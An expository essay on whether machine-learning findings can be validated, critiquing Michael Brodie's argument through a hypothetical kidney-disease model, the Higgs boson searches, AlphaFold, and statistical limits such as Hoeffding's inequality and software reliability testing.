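# Can data-driven discoveries be validated? The missing explanations and interpretations of machine-derived findings

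## Validation, explanation and data-driven findings: the basic ideas

A data-driven finding is a claim about the world that comes from a pattern an algorithm found in data, rather than from a hypothesis stated beforehand. Many such findings now come from machine learning, in which programs adjust their internal numbers to fit a set of examples. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can validate these findings the way scientists validate other claims. The computer scientist Michael Brodie argues that the findings lack explanations and that nobody can prove them complete or correct.

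### From hospital records to a published claim

Suppose a hospital holds the records of 100,000 patients who showed no sign of kidney disease in 2015, and 5,000 of them developed it over the next five years. A research team wants to predict which ones. It turns each patient's 2015 record into a list of numbers, x, covering age, blood results, prescriptions and every test a doctor ordered. It then sets a label, y, to 1 if the patient developed the disease and 0 otherwise.

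The team then picks a neural network, which is a formula f with, here, a million adjustable numbers, or parameters. The formula takes x and returns a score between 0 and 1. Training is a search for parameter values that bring the scores close to the outcomes. The program measures the error L for each patient, averages it over all n patients in the training data, (1/n) Σ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers this average. It repeats this step many thousands of times. The resulting function is the trained model, produced without anyone telling the program anything about kidneys.

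A low average error at this stage proves little, because a formula with a million parameters can largely memorize the patients it was fitted to. The team therefore set aside 20,000 randomly chosen patients before training began. Of these, 1,000 developed the disease. A held-out test checks a model's predictions on data kept out of its training. In this one, the model flags 1,500 of the 20,000 patients, and 800 of those developed the disease. It catches 80 percent of the cases, and a little under half of its alarms are false. Flagging 1,500 patients at random would have caught about 75 cases.

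The team publishes a paper claiming that routine records reveal kidney disease up to five years before diagnosis. No one on the team knows what the model is detecting, and the test supports only the narrower claim that its scores predict later diagnoses among this hospital's patients.

### Checking a conventional claim about the same disease

A second team suspects that a common painkiller damages the kidneys. Before collecting any data, it writes down its hypothesis, the measure of kidney function it will use and the analysis it will run. It recruits people who need a painkiller anyway, and a coin toss decides whether each one gets the suspect drug or an equally effective alternative. The coin toss breaks the link between the drug and everything else about the patient, so sicker people no longer take more of it. If kidney function after three years differs between the groups by more than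 chance could plausibly explain, the drug is the likely cause. Teams in other countries then repeat the trial.

There may also be a mechanism. Suppose the drug narrows the small vessels that carry blood to the kidney. Then an unrelated drug that narrows the same vessels should do similar damage, and dehydrated patients should fare worse. Researchers didn't know whether these predictions were true when they formed the hypothesis, so they can test it by checking them.

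Demands of this sort are old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell required a hypothesis to account for the known facts and to predict phenomena not yet observed. A modern statement, *Big data need big theory too*, calls for quantitative predictions derived from a theory, later measurements to test them, and a statistical analysis of how well the two agree. The same paper concedes that biology and medicine often fall short of this and rationalize observations after the fact. Many conventional medical claims would therefore fail this check, which matters when using it to judge an algorithm.

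The kidney model could meet part of the standard. Its held-out predictions concerned outcomes already on file, but the team could score today's patients, keep the scores unchanged and compare them with the patients' outcomes five years later. That would be a real forecast, though it would still involve no experiment or mechanism.

### Verification, validation and related terms

Verification is checking that the intended analysis was carried out correctly. For the kidney model, this means reviewing the code and confirming that none of the 20,000 test patients are in the training data and that a 1 in the outcome column stands for a diagnosis. Validation is checking that a result is true of the phenomenon it is meant to describe, in this case kidney disease.

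A finding can pass verification and fail validation. For example, doctors at this hospital might order a certain urine test whenever something about a patient worries them, and the order goes into the record whatever the result. The model may have learned to give high scores to patients with that order, in which case it is detecting the doctors' suspicions. The headline claim would then be misleading, even though the code is correct and the held-out test was run properly, because the doctors had already begun to notice these patients.

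External validation is a test on data from another place, time or population than the training data. At a second hospital, which gives the urine test to everyone on admission, an order for the test carries no information, and the model might catch only 300 of 1,000 cases instead of 800. The original held-out test could not have revealed this, because the same doctors had treated all 100,000 patients. Success at another hospital would show that the predictions hold more widely, but not what they are based on, particularly if doctors there had the same habits.

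Brodie distinguishes explanation from interpretation, though the two words are near-synonyms in ordinary speech and much of the technical literature. In his view, verification requires an explanation, which is an account of how the model reached its result. For example, a patient might have scored 0.83 chiefly because of the urine-test order. Validation requires an interpretation, which is an account of what the result means for the original problem. In this case, the interpretation might be that a doctor ordered the test out of worry about early symptoms. Someone could have the explanation and still not know why patients with that order fall ill.

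The kidney model has neither, because it is opaque, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from its inputs to its outputs. The team can print all million parameters and, given enough years, could redo the arithmetic by hand, but nobody can tell from these why the model produces a given output.

These words have different meanings in different fields. Whewell's "verification" is closer to "validation" as used here, while machine-learning engineers use "validation" in another sense when they call the data that helps them choose between models a "validation set".

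### Discovery and justification

One view is that the origin of a claim should not count against it. Philosophers of science standardly express this idea by separating the context of discovery from the context of justification. Hans Reichenbach (1938) named the two in *Experience and Prediction*, where he contrasted the way a thinker finds a theorem with the way the thinker presents it to the public. Richardson points out in *Freedom in a Scientific Society* that the idea is older than the names. Reichenbach observed that real thinking is vague and skips steps. He concluded that the theory of knowledge should study a "rational reconstruction" of it, an orderly chain of operations from starting point to conclusion.

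Later writers mostly used the pair for a simpler distinction, between conceiving a theory and validating it. Aufrecht (2018), in *On the Fall of Reichenbach's Contexts*, argues that the distinction has no single meaning, and that even Reichenbach's reconstruction was meant to preserve the thinker's logical errors so that a critic could judge them afterwards. For the kidney model, a plain version that Aufrecht takes from a 2006 paper by Sturm and Gigerenzer is enough. It separates how someone came to accept a claim from whether the claim is justified.

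On that version, the first team did nothing wrong by using an algorithm to search for patterns. Their claim would need the same support if it had come from a hunch.

The distinction fits the painkiller hypothesis better than it fits the model. The hypothesis is a sentence that a critic can test without considering who thought of it. The algorithm produced a function with a million parameters, and much of the reason to believe its scores comes from how it was made, including which records went in and which patients were left out. Bacon and Newton would have found this less odd than a twentieth-century philosopher might. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both held that a proper method of arriving at a claim also helps to justify it. The rival view, that support comes from testing a claim's consequences, spread in the nineteenth century. A held-out test evaluates the model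 by its consequences, but the result is informative only if the procedure behind it was sound. Unlike Reichenbach's mathematician, the team also cannot publish a line of reasoning for others to check step by step.

### Exploratory and confirmatory analysis

A related distinction, from the American statistician John Tukey, further clarifies what those 20,000 test patients can establish. In *Styles of data analysis, and their implications for statistical computing*, Tukey (1980) described exploratory data analysis as detective work. A good exploratory tool turns up many clues, some of which further data will not support. What he called critical analysis attaches standard errors and similar measures to those clues. Confirmatory analysis does the same on an "unexplored body of data", with the calculations already chosen on the basis of an earlier exploration, a theory or a plan.

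Tukey wanted the exploratory label because scientists often cannot plan for what they will later think of doing, according to *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking* (2026). In exchange, nobody was to take a promising exploratory result seriously as science until later studies had confirmed it. Current usage is similar. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) describes confirmatory work as starting from hypotheses fixed beforehand, deliberately restricting the analyst's freedom, and often requiring new data.

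In these terms, training the kidney model was exploration on an enormous scale. The 20,000 held-out patients have not been explored, so one test on them confirms a claim, but only the narrow one about this hospital's diagnoses. If the team tries forty models on those patients and publishes the best, it has explored their data too, and the reported accuracy will probably be too high. Tukey also warned that standard errors cover only the uncertainty the data can reveal, and that assessing the uncertainty caused by the data's own limitations takes judgement. The doctors' habit of ordering urine tests when worried causes uncertainty of this second kind, and a larger sample from the same hospital would not reveal it.

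Tukey (1980) also defended exploration in a companion piece, *We need both exploratory and confirmatory*, where he remarked that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer. Exploratory work does harm when it is presented as confirmatory. According to *Position* (2024), a paper on research practice in machine learning, most empirical work in the field mixes exploratory method-building with research that is only supposedly confirmatory. Feest and Devezer (2025) worry that if exploration means only the analysis of finished data, people stop asking where the data came from and whether they are any good. That is a serious gap for hospital records, which doctors and clerks compile for their own purposes.

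A statistician disputes the distinction itself in a 2025 blog post, *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing*, arguing that graphs and p-values are both ways of checking a model. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if chance alone were at work.) This seems right about techniques, and Tukey himself called exploration an attitude, not a bundle of techniques. But the argument does not address whether anyone had already searched the data that supposedly confirm the kidney model, which is the question that matters for that model.

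### "The End of Theory"

In June 2008 Chris Anderson, the editor-in-chief of *Wired*, argued in an essay called "The End of Theory" that huge quantities of data were making hypotheses and models obsolete and that correlation would suffice. His examples included Google, which ranked web pages by their incoming links without asking why one page was better than another. The first replies appeared within days. *The End of Theory?* (2008), a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), granted that enough data can rule out coincidence, but said the main difficulty is finding the cause of a correlation. If spinach eaters have strong muscles, spinach may build muscle, people in poor health may dislike spinach, or some syndrome may cause both the weakness and the dislike, and sound advice depends on knowing which is true. Another post called *The End of Theory* (2008), on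 the blog Earning My Turns, objected that Anderson's favourite algorithms contained statistical models, and that without constraints from scientific theory they would just memorize the data. In *What Good is a Theory?*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2008) pointed out that Kepler had already found the regularities in planetary motion, yet Newton's mechanics, from which they can be derived, was still a large step forward because it let people understand what was going on. In *All we want are the facts, ma'am*, Google's research director, Peter Norvig, denied making a remark about succeeding without models that Anderson had attributed to him, and reported that Anderson later told him "I was going for a reaction." Norvig argued that even predicting a coin from a thousand past tosses takes a theory that the future will resemble the past and that the price of gold is irrelevant. The replies are more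 convincing than the essay, but the attitude it expressed has persisted. In *Big data*, Succi and Coveney (2019) were still arguing that the boldest claims for big data needed toning down, and *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes a "theory-free ideal" as rampant in data-driven research, mostly in how researchers talk about their methods and seldom as a position anyone defends.

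### Three questions

Few people now defend Anderson's position outright, but rejecting it leaves open three questions about the kidney model, which predicts well but which nobody understands. First, can its finding be explained, both in how the model arrived at its scores and in what they mean for the disease? Second, can the finding be shown to be complete? That could mean that it leaves out nothing relevant, which is doubtful when the records contain nothing about diet or work, or that every step leading to it is known, from the doctor's first note to the final score. Third, can the finding be validated as a truth about kidney disease and not just about one hospital's records?

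## Michael Brodie's argument that data science results cannot be validated

Brodie, who works at Harvard's Data Systems Laboratory, would answer no to all three questions about the kidney model. He gave his reasons in *Defining data science* (2023) and *A data science axiology* (2023), and developed them in *A framework for understanding data science* (2024). In a sentence that appears in all three papers, he objects that the probabilities and correlations data science yields may hold only for one method or data set, that nobody can prove them complete or correct, and that they come without explanations or interpretations.

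Brodie's argument that data science results cannot be validated is aimed at what he calls AI-based data science, in which an algorithm does the learning that a person used to do. He also counts mathematics, statistics and simulation as data science, but he describes these "conventional" methods as transparent. He expects AI-based data science to overtake science as a means of discovery, but he worries about acting on what it finds. In *A data science axiology*, he rules it out for predicting failures at nuclear power plants and for life-critical medical problems in which no risk is acceptable.

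### Two sides of a problem

Brodie divides problem-solving into a domain side, which deals with the real phenomenon, and an analytical side, which deals with a mathematical or computational representation of it. Each side has four levels: a model, a problem, a solution and a result. In the painkiller trial, the domain model is what physiologists know about kidneys, the problem is whether the drug harms them, the solution is the trial, and the result is what happens to the patients' kidneys. The corresponding analytical levels are a statistical model of kidney function, a hypothesis about one of its parameters, the planned calculation, and the resulting number.

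"Domain-analysis maps" link each item to its counterpart. In the trial, one such map is the rule that this parameter represents the harm the drug does. Brodie holds that in science these maps always establish equivalence, so each side can help explain and check the other. Scientists make discoveries on the domain side, by measuring the phenomenon itself, and use analysis to plan and confirm the measurement.

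Data science works in the opposite direction. An algorithm finds a pattern on the analytical side, and someone must then translate it to the domain. On the domain side, the kidney team knows the problem but little else. On the analytical side, the untrained network serves as the model, its training method as the problem, the trained model as the solution, and a score of 0.83 as a result. Turning 0.83 into a statement about someone's kidneys requires a map, which the calculation does not provide. The team supplied one by interpreting the score as a sign of disease, though it may have reflected a doctor's worry instead.

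### The Discover and Interpret phases

In Brodie's scheme, work on either kind of problem has two phases. In the Discover phase, people define the problem, design an experiment or analysis, apply it and analyse the results. In the Interpret phase, they explain the solution and interpret the result, verify the explanation and validate the interpretation, submit the work to a journal or similar authority, and add it to accepted knowledge.

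Scientists complete much of the Interpret phase during the Discover phase. In *Defining data science*, Brodie says explanations and interpretations are "inherent in the scientific method". An experiment's design explains how the result was reached, and its hypothesis states in advance what the result will mean. The painkiller researchers wrote down what a difference between the groups would show before they recruited anyone.

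A trained model comes with no such statement. People chose the network and the training method, but not what the network learned. Brodie concludes that there is "no theoretical or practical basis" for the Interpret phase in AI-based data science. People have to put one together from intuition, expertise and "guardrails". Brodie uses this word for constraints that engineers find by trial and error, which limit a model's behaviour without guaranteeing it.

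His argument can be put in four steps:

1. A result answers a question about the world only when someone has verified an explanation of how the analysis reached it and validated an interpretation of what it means.
2. A scientific experiment supplies both, through its design and its hypothesis.
3. A trained model supplies neither, because an algorithm did the learning and nobody knows what it learned.
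4. Data science therefore cannot validate its own results, and anyone who relies on them is relying on something else as well.

Brodie qualifies the opening premise by allowing that people do not need to know the solution behind a result if they can show by other means that the result meets its requirements. His argument depends more on the claim about scientific experiments, since without it there is no contrast between science and data science.

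### Three conditions for finding a pattern

Brodie also gives a more specific reason for doubt. Whether a trained model finds a valuable pattern in new data depends, he says, on at least three things:

- The pattern is present in the data under analysis.
- The method is capable of finding it.
- Training taught the model to find it, which requires that the training data contained enough of the pattern.

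Brodie thinks people could check whether the pattern is present, but only through a resource-intensive and exhaustive analysis outside data science. A year earlier, in *A data science axiology*, he had called the pattern's presence impossible to prove. In his view, researchers cannot prove the method's capability or the training's success and can only probe them by experiment.

These conditions matter most when a model finds nothing. Suppose early kidney damage leaves a trace in the blood and the model misses it. The hospital may have measured the wrong substances, the network may be too small, or the training data may contain too few early cases. The team can't tell from the failure which of these happened, so the failure is only weak evidence that no trace exists. The team learns more from a success. If a model correctly flags 800 of 1,000 held-out cases, all three conditions have been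 met for some pattern. The team still doesn't know whether that pattern is kidney damage or a habit of ordering urine tests, and the three conditions don't help determine which it is.

### The Higgs boson and AlphaFold

Brodie illustrates the contrast with two famous successes. One is the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that Peter Higgs proposed in 1964 and that physicists found in 2012 at the CERN laboratory's Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together. The other is AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Brodie fills in his scheme for them roughly as follows.

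| | Higgs boson search | AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Domain model | The Standard Model of particle physics, without the Higgs boson | Known only in part |
| Domain problem | Does the Higgs boson exist? | What shape does this protein take? |
| Domain solution | The collider, set up for the search | Unknown |
| Analytical side | A simulation of the Standard Model | An ensemble of 32 deep-learning models |
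| Link between the sides | Verified maps | A map that people draw and nobody can prove |

In Brodie's account, the physicists stated a hypothesis, built a machine to test it on real particles, and used the simulation to mirror that experiment. DeepMind's researchers had no domain solution to mirror. Their networks produce a structure, which people then interpret.

The CMS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a new boson at a mass of 125 GeV*, and the ATLAS Collaboration (2012), in *Observation of a New Particle*, reported the discovery from two separate detectors. The theory doesn't predict the particle's mass, as the CMS physicists point out, and they had to search from 110 to 160 GeV (a unit physicists use for the energy equivalent of mass). Brodie says that the hypothesis specified the mass, which he gives as 125.35 GeV, but that figure is a measurement nobody could have had before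 the discovery.

The search was also less direct than his scheme suggests. A Higgs boson decays almost immediately, and the detectors record only its decay products. One important type of decay produces two photons, but many other processes do too. The ATLAS physicists selected 59,039 two-photon events and expected about 190 of them to come from Higgs bosons, but could not tell which ones. The evidence was a small bump at one mass in an otherwise smooth distribution of events, and finding it took a great deal of data analysis.

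### Machine learning in the Higgs searches

Some of that analysis used machine learning. The CMS Collaboration trained a boosted decision tree to score two-photon events. A decision tree sorts events by a series of yes-or-no questions, and boosting combines many trees, with later ones trained to correct the mistakes of earlier ones. The inputs included the quality of each photon measurement, the expected precision of the mass and how the photons were moving. CMS sorted events into five classes by score, discarded the least promising class and looked for a bump in the other four. The ATLAS Collaboration used a neural network to identify photons in its 2011 data, but returned to fixed criteria for the 2012 data to ensure reliable performance.

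Brodie could reply that decision trees are on his list of conventional, transparent methods. That defense works for a single tree but less well for a sum of many, and by his own classification ATLAS's neural network is not one of those methods. He has also used the Higgs discovery in different ways. In *Defining data science* he says that the Higgs experiment "used data science" to find the particle's signature, and in *A data science axiology* he lists the discovery among the benefits of data science. By 2024 he was using it as his model of science. These uses are consistent, since he thinks that science and data science each make use of the other, but they imply that using a trained model in the analysis does not by itself prevent validation.

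The CMS Collaboration took several precautions that made it unnecessary to know what the trees had learned:

- The physicists constructed the inputs describing the photons' motion so that they carried no information about the mass of the pair. The trees therefore had little opportunity to create a bump by favouring events near one mass.
- They estimated the background by fitting smooth curves to the real data, without relying on simulation.
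- They fixed the whole procedure before looking at the region where a signal might appear.
- They calibrated the photon energies on decays of the Z boson, a particle whose mass was already known.
- They ran a second analysis with simpler selection criteria.

Physicists measure the strength of a bump in standard deviations, or sigma, and a higher number means that background alone is less likely to have produced it. In the two-photon events, the analysis with the trees gave 4.1 sigma and the simpler one gave 3.7. A different decay, into two Z bosons, gave 3.2 sigma at nearly the same mass, and all the CMS channels together gave 5.0. ATLAS independently obtained 5.9 sigma, and the chance that background alone would produce a bump at least that large is about 1.7 in a billion. If the trees had learned something useless, the main effect would have been a less sensitive search.

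Not all of these precautions were available in every channel. When CMS looked for decays into bottom quarks, it searched for an excess in the tree scores, so it needed to predict their distribution correctly. According to *Boosted decision trees* (2022), a review of the technique in particle physics, the trees will exploit any mismatch between simulated and real data and so mislead the analyst. CMS checked the predicted scores against real events from regions where background dominates. The bottom-quark channel contributed very little to the discovery, with an excess of only 0.7 sigma.

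### Whether science is as certain as Brodie says

No published reply to Brodie's three papers has been found. The most useful objections come from earlier work by philosophers and scientists on other subjects.

Brodie describes scientific knowledge as certain and universal. He says that once scientists have run an experiment to establish a result and run it again to show that the result repeats, it "need never be repeated". His footnote mentions that David Hume disputed scientific induction in 1748, and Hume's objection is a serious problem for Brodie's claim. Hume pointed out that any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that nature will go on as before. Logic cannot establish this assumption, because nature could change without contradiction. Nor can experience, because arguing that the assumption will keep working because it has worked so far relies on the assumption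 itself. Later theorists gave the problem mathematical form, but Hume's version already applies equally to the painkiller trial and the kidney model.

Brodie acknowledges in *A data science axiology* that even the founders of science found it implausible that induction yields universal truth, and he suggests that the uncertain results of data science may be more realistic. That may be right, but he can't also use the certainty of science to show what data science lacks. The Higgs physicists claimed less than he claims for them. The CMS Collaboration concluded that its results were consistent, within uncertainties, with a Standard Model Higgs boson, and that more data would allow a more rigorous test. The ATLAS Collaboration described its results as "compatible with" such a boson.

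The French physicist Pierre Duhem raised a different difficulty in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906). He argued that an experiment in physics always tests a hypothesis together with the theory of the instruments and many other assumptions. If the prediction fails, at least one of these is false, but the experiment doesn't show which. His example was Léon Foucault's finding in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water than in air, which many physicists took as proof that light is a wave and not a stream of particles. Duhem replied that the experiment had refuted the system of assumptions about light particles as a whole, and that someone might have saved the particle hypothesis by changing another assumption. The failure of one theory also couldn't prove the other, because nobody could be sure that these were the only two possibilities, and physicists later adopted a theory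 of light that differs from both.

Duhem's point applies directly to Brodie's maps. The CMS result assumes that a calibration made with electrons also holds for photons, and this assumption is part of a map between the data and the particle. The CMS physicists list it among their main sources of error in measuring the mass. They tested it as well as they could and quantified the remaining uncertainty, which is much less than proving equivalence. The kidney team has a similar problem. If its model fails at a second hospital, the cause could be the model, the way clerks there code diagnoses, or a real difference between the patients.

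Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz (1994) came closest to Brodie's conclusion in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*. They wrote about models built from known physical equations, such as those that predict groundwater flow, and argued that nobody can verify or validate such a model of a natural system. The system is open, so some inputs are always unknown, such as how easily water passes through the rock between two boreholes. Different models can also produce the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel out. A correct prediction gives the model some support, but inferring from it that the model is true is a fallacy, because a false model could have made the same prediction.

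They do not mention opacity, and their argument does not depend on it, because an expert can read every equation in a groundwater model. Brodie gives weather prediction models as an example of conventional methods that experts can explain and interpret, but these are also numerical models of an open natural system. If validating a result means proving it true, nobody can validate a weather model, a groundwater model or a kidney model, for a reason that has little to do with machine learning. If it means testing the result severely enough for a given use, trained models may sometimes pass.

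### Whether experiments must try every combination

Brodie also sees a deep difference between the two fields in how many factors they can handle. He says an experiment must evaluate every combination of the factors that might cause an effect. With N factors, each either present or absent, that makes 2^N cases. Four factors need 16 cases and ten need 1,024, which in his view is why most experiments use fewer than ten factors. He argues that data science has no such limit, citing a language model with a trillion parameters.

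The comparison is between different kinds of things, because a parameter is an adjustable number in a formula, not a possible cause that someone varies. The rule is also wrong as a general account of experiments. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), the statistician R. A. Fisher explained how to deal with a large number of factors by randomisation. The painkiller trial has two groups, not 2^N, although its patients differ in age, diet, genes and much else. The coin toss makes the groups similar on average in all these respects, and in others nobody has thought of. If a fifth of patients smoke and each group has 1,000 people, chance will typically leave the two smoking rates about two percentage points apart, and the statistical analysis allows for imbalances of this size. The trial gives up detail, because it estimates the drug's average effect and not its effect in a specific group such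 as elderly smokers with diabetes.

Experimenters who do want to vary many factors can use a fractional design, a method that David Finney described in 1945. Take three factors, A, B and C, and write −1 for the low setting of each and +1 for the high setting. A full experiment has eight runs. A half-size one keeps only the four runs in which C equals A times B:

| Run | A | B | C | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
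| 1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | y₁ |
| 2 | +1 | −1 | −1 | y₂ |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −1 | y₃ |
| 4 | +1 | +1 | +1 | y₄ |

The estimated effect of A is the average outcome with A high minus the average with A low, (y₂ + y₄)/2 − (y₁ + y₃)/2. Within each pair of runs, B and C are each high once and low once, so their separate effects cancel. But B times C always equals A in these four runs, so the experimenter will mistake any joint effect of B and C beyond their separate ones for an effect of A. Where such joint effects are small, the same method can handle 15 factors in 16 runs instead of the 32,768 a full design would need.

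Measuring every possible joint effect without assumptions therefore requires observing all 2^N combinations, in data science as well as in experiments. Thirty yes-or-no entries in a hospital record allow more than a billion combinations, and data on 100,000 patients would leave out almost all of them. The kidney model scores the missing combinations by treating them as similar to ones in its data, which is also an assumption. The experimenter with the fractional design can state the assumption and add runs to test it, whereas a neural network's assumption is implicit in its architecture and training. This difference supports Brodie's general view, but it is not the difference he claims.

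Brodie's own example doesn't follow the rule. The CMS Collaboration collected data at two collision energies and looked for every candidate mass in the same set of collisions.

### Where the wording shifts

Some of the disagreement over Brodie's claim would depend on which version one reads. In June 2023, a footnote in *Defining data science* described validation in data science as "not currently possible". A month later, the corresponding footnote in *A data science axiology* called it "impossible". The June version describes the state of the art, and better tools could make it false. The July version rules out validation in principle, which requires an argument that no tool could ever succeed, and Brodie does not give one. Elsewhere in the July paper he says that whether data science is inherently inscrutable is "yet to be determined", which supports only the weaker claim. He also usually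 pairs explanation with verification, but at least once with validation, so "cannot be validated" sometimes refers to how a model works and sometimes to what its results mean.

Brodie also uses "complete" in two senses, the same two that applied to the kidney finding. In the first, a result is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant. No scientific result is provably complete in this sense, because a factor that nobody has considered might always matter. Brodie uses this sense in both 2023 papers when he calls scientific results "not provably complete", which seems to put science and data science in the same position. He uses it again in the introduction to the 2024 paper, where he calls scientific knowledge incomplete. In the second sense, a solution is complete if people understand every step. He uses this sense elsewhere in the 2024 paper when he says that solutions are complete in science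 and incomplete in data science, and he says that the components of a scientific solution are all "fully understood".

The only possible difference between the two fields is whether researchers understand every step, and that difference is less clear-cut than Brodie suggests. Physicists understood the purpose of the boosted tree in the CMS analysis and could test its behaviour, but they did not follow how it combined its inputs for each event. Many drugs have also passed randomised trials before anyone knew how they worked. Researchers can understand a step partially, and how much the missing understanding matters depends on whether another check makes up for it.

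The most important shift in Brodie's argument comes in his discussion of AlphaFold. He says that its solution and its interpretation are "neither understood nor provable", but adds that people establish their validity "with means outside of data science", such as expert knowledge and cryo-electron microscopy, which uses an electron beam to produce images of frozen molecules. AlphaFold's results can therefore be validated, but not by data science. However, Brodie draws the boundary differently in his two examples. He counts the collider used to validate the Higgs result as part of science, but the microscope used to validate AlphaFold's results as outside data science. Without the collider, a simulation of the Standard Model could not have shown that the Higgs boson exists either. Analysis alone cannot validate either result, but both can be tested when the measurements are included.

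### The claim that survives

The remaining claim, that analysis of the data cannot by itself validate its own results, is correct but narrower than "data science results cannot be validated".

Two hospitals could have identical records even if doctors at one order a urine test when a patient worries them, while doctors at the other order it for everyone with a certain inherited trait that damages the kidneys. The model would give the same scores in both places, as would a simple regression or any other calculation, so no calculation on the records can reveal which hospital they came from. Someone has to add a fact that the records don't contain, perhaps by asking the doctors why they order the test, or by ordering it for patients chosen at random.

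The held-out test supported a modest claim about this hospital's own patients, but even that claim depends on facts of this kind. The team has to know that it chose the 20,000 patients at random and that a 1 in the outcome column means a diagnosis.

Opacity worsens the problem but doesn't cause it. If the kidney team could see that the urine-test order was driving the scores, it would know what to ask the doctors, but with a million unreadable parameters, it may not think to ask. For the Higgs boson, the additional facts came from known particles, a second detector and a theory that predicted which decays to look for. For AlphaFold, they come from measured protein structures, but the kidney team has published its finding without any additional facts.

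## Mathematical limits on validating a finding from data alone

Several theorems determine how much anyone can learn from a set of records, and therefore how much the kidney team could learn from the hospital's database alone. One helps the team because it provides a guarantee even for a model that nobody understands. The others set limits that apply whether or not a model is opaque, including to regressions and tables of percentages. Some of these limits also apply to theories that people come up with on their own.

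### What a held-out test guarantees

On its 20,000 test patients, the kidney model missed 200 people who fell ill and raised 700 false alarms, so its error rate was 4.5 percent. The team wants to know how far this could be from the true rate, p, among all patients of the same kind. The statistician Wassily Hoeffding published an inequality in 1963 that answers the question. For n independent test cases,

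P(|observed error rate − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

The left side is the probability that the error rate measured on the test differs from the true error rate by ε or more. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives a margin of √(ln 40 / 2n), which holds with at least 95 percent confidence. For 10,000 cases, the margin is √(3.69 / 20,000), or about 1.4 percentage points. For the team's 20,000 cases, the margin is just under one point, so the true error rate probably lies between 3.5 and 5.5 percent.

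The inequality holds because independent errors seldom pile up in the same direction. Let Zᵢ be 1 if the model errs on patient i and 0 otherwise, and let S be the sum of all the differences Zᵢ − p, which is the number of errors in excess of the expected number. The proof takes three steps:

1. For any positive number s, the quantity e^(sS) is at least e^(snε) whenever S is at least nε. The probability of such an excess is therefore at most the average value of e^(sS) divided by e^(snε).
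2. Because the patients are independent, this average is a product of n separate averages, one per patient. Hoeffding showed that each is at most e^(s²/8).
3. The bound is now e^(ns²/8 − snε). It is smallest when s = 4ε, where it equals e^(−2nε²). Allowing for too few errors as well as too many doubles it.

This argument does not depend on the number of parameters, so its guarantee is the same for a network with a million parameters as for a short rule, and it does not require an explanation of either. If "validate" meant only estimating how often a model errs on cases like those already tested, Brodie would be wrong.

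However, the guarantee applies to the overall error rate, which is a poor measure of what the model achieves. A rule that flagged nobody would make 1,000 errors on the same patients, an error rate of only 5 percent. The share of future cases that the model flags is more useful, but the estimate of that share depends only on the 1,000 people who fell ill. The margin therefore grows to 4.3 points, and the true figure could be anywhere from 76 to 84 percent.

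The margin also holds only if the team settled on its model before looking at the test results. If the team reports the best of forty models, multiplying the right side of the inequality by 40 accounts for the greater chance of a lucky score, and the margin for the overall error rate rises from just under one point to 1.4. This correction is valid only if the team fixed all forty models beforehand, rather than adjusting them in response to their test scores.

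A more serious restriction is that future patients must come from the same distribution as the test patients, with the same mix of illnesses and the same recording habits. The second hospital's patients do not, so the share of cases caught there could fall from 80 percent to 30, far outside the 4.3-point margin, without contradicting the inequality. Testing a million more patients from the first hospital would shrink the margin almost to nothing but would not reveal the drop.

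### Systems that must almost never fail

A margin of one percentage point is too wide for a system that must not fail more than once in a million uses. The calculation is simpler when a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np) when p is small. That probability falls to 5 percent when np equals ln 20, which is about 3. This is the basis of the rule of three in statistics: if n trials produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses therefore takes about three million clean trials. Likewise, a painkiller that seriously harms none of the 3,000 people who take it in a trial might still seriously harm one in 1,000.

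In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli worked out what such limits mean for programs that control aircraft or nuclear reactors. The usual requirement is a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion for a mission of one to ten hours. A program that meets the stricter figure on ten-hour missions fails about once every ten billion hours on average, so engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait an average of 114 years.

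Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to reduce the testing required. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate per input fell from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

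The other way is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million inputs, and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than they would expect if the failures were independent. Testing cannot establish independence for very reliable programs either, because their joint failures are too rare to observe. Validating the kidney model by training several more networks on the same records and checking whether they agree has the same weakness, because all of them could have learned to rely on the urine-test order.

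These results support Brodie's refusal to let AI-based data science predict failures at nuclear plants, though the reason is unrelated to learning from data, since Butler and Finelli discussed ordinary programs that engineers could read. Bev Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise found that only relatively modest levels of software reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate by statistical testing.

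The limit applies to testing a system without looking inside it. Engineers who can read a program can reason about it and sometimes prove that it meets its specification. Butler and Finelli concluded that in the ultra-reliable range, the choice between design methods has to be based on extrapolation or on this kind of non-experimental reasoning. A trained network gives engineers much less to reason from, so its opacity makes validation harder.

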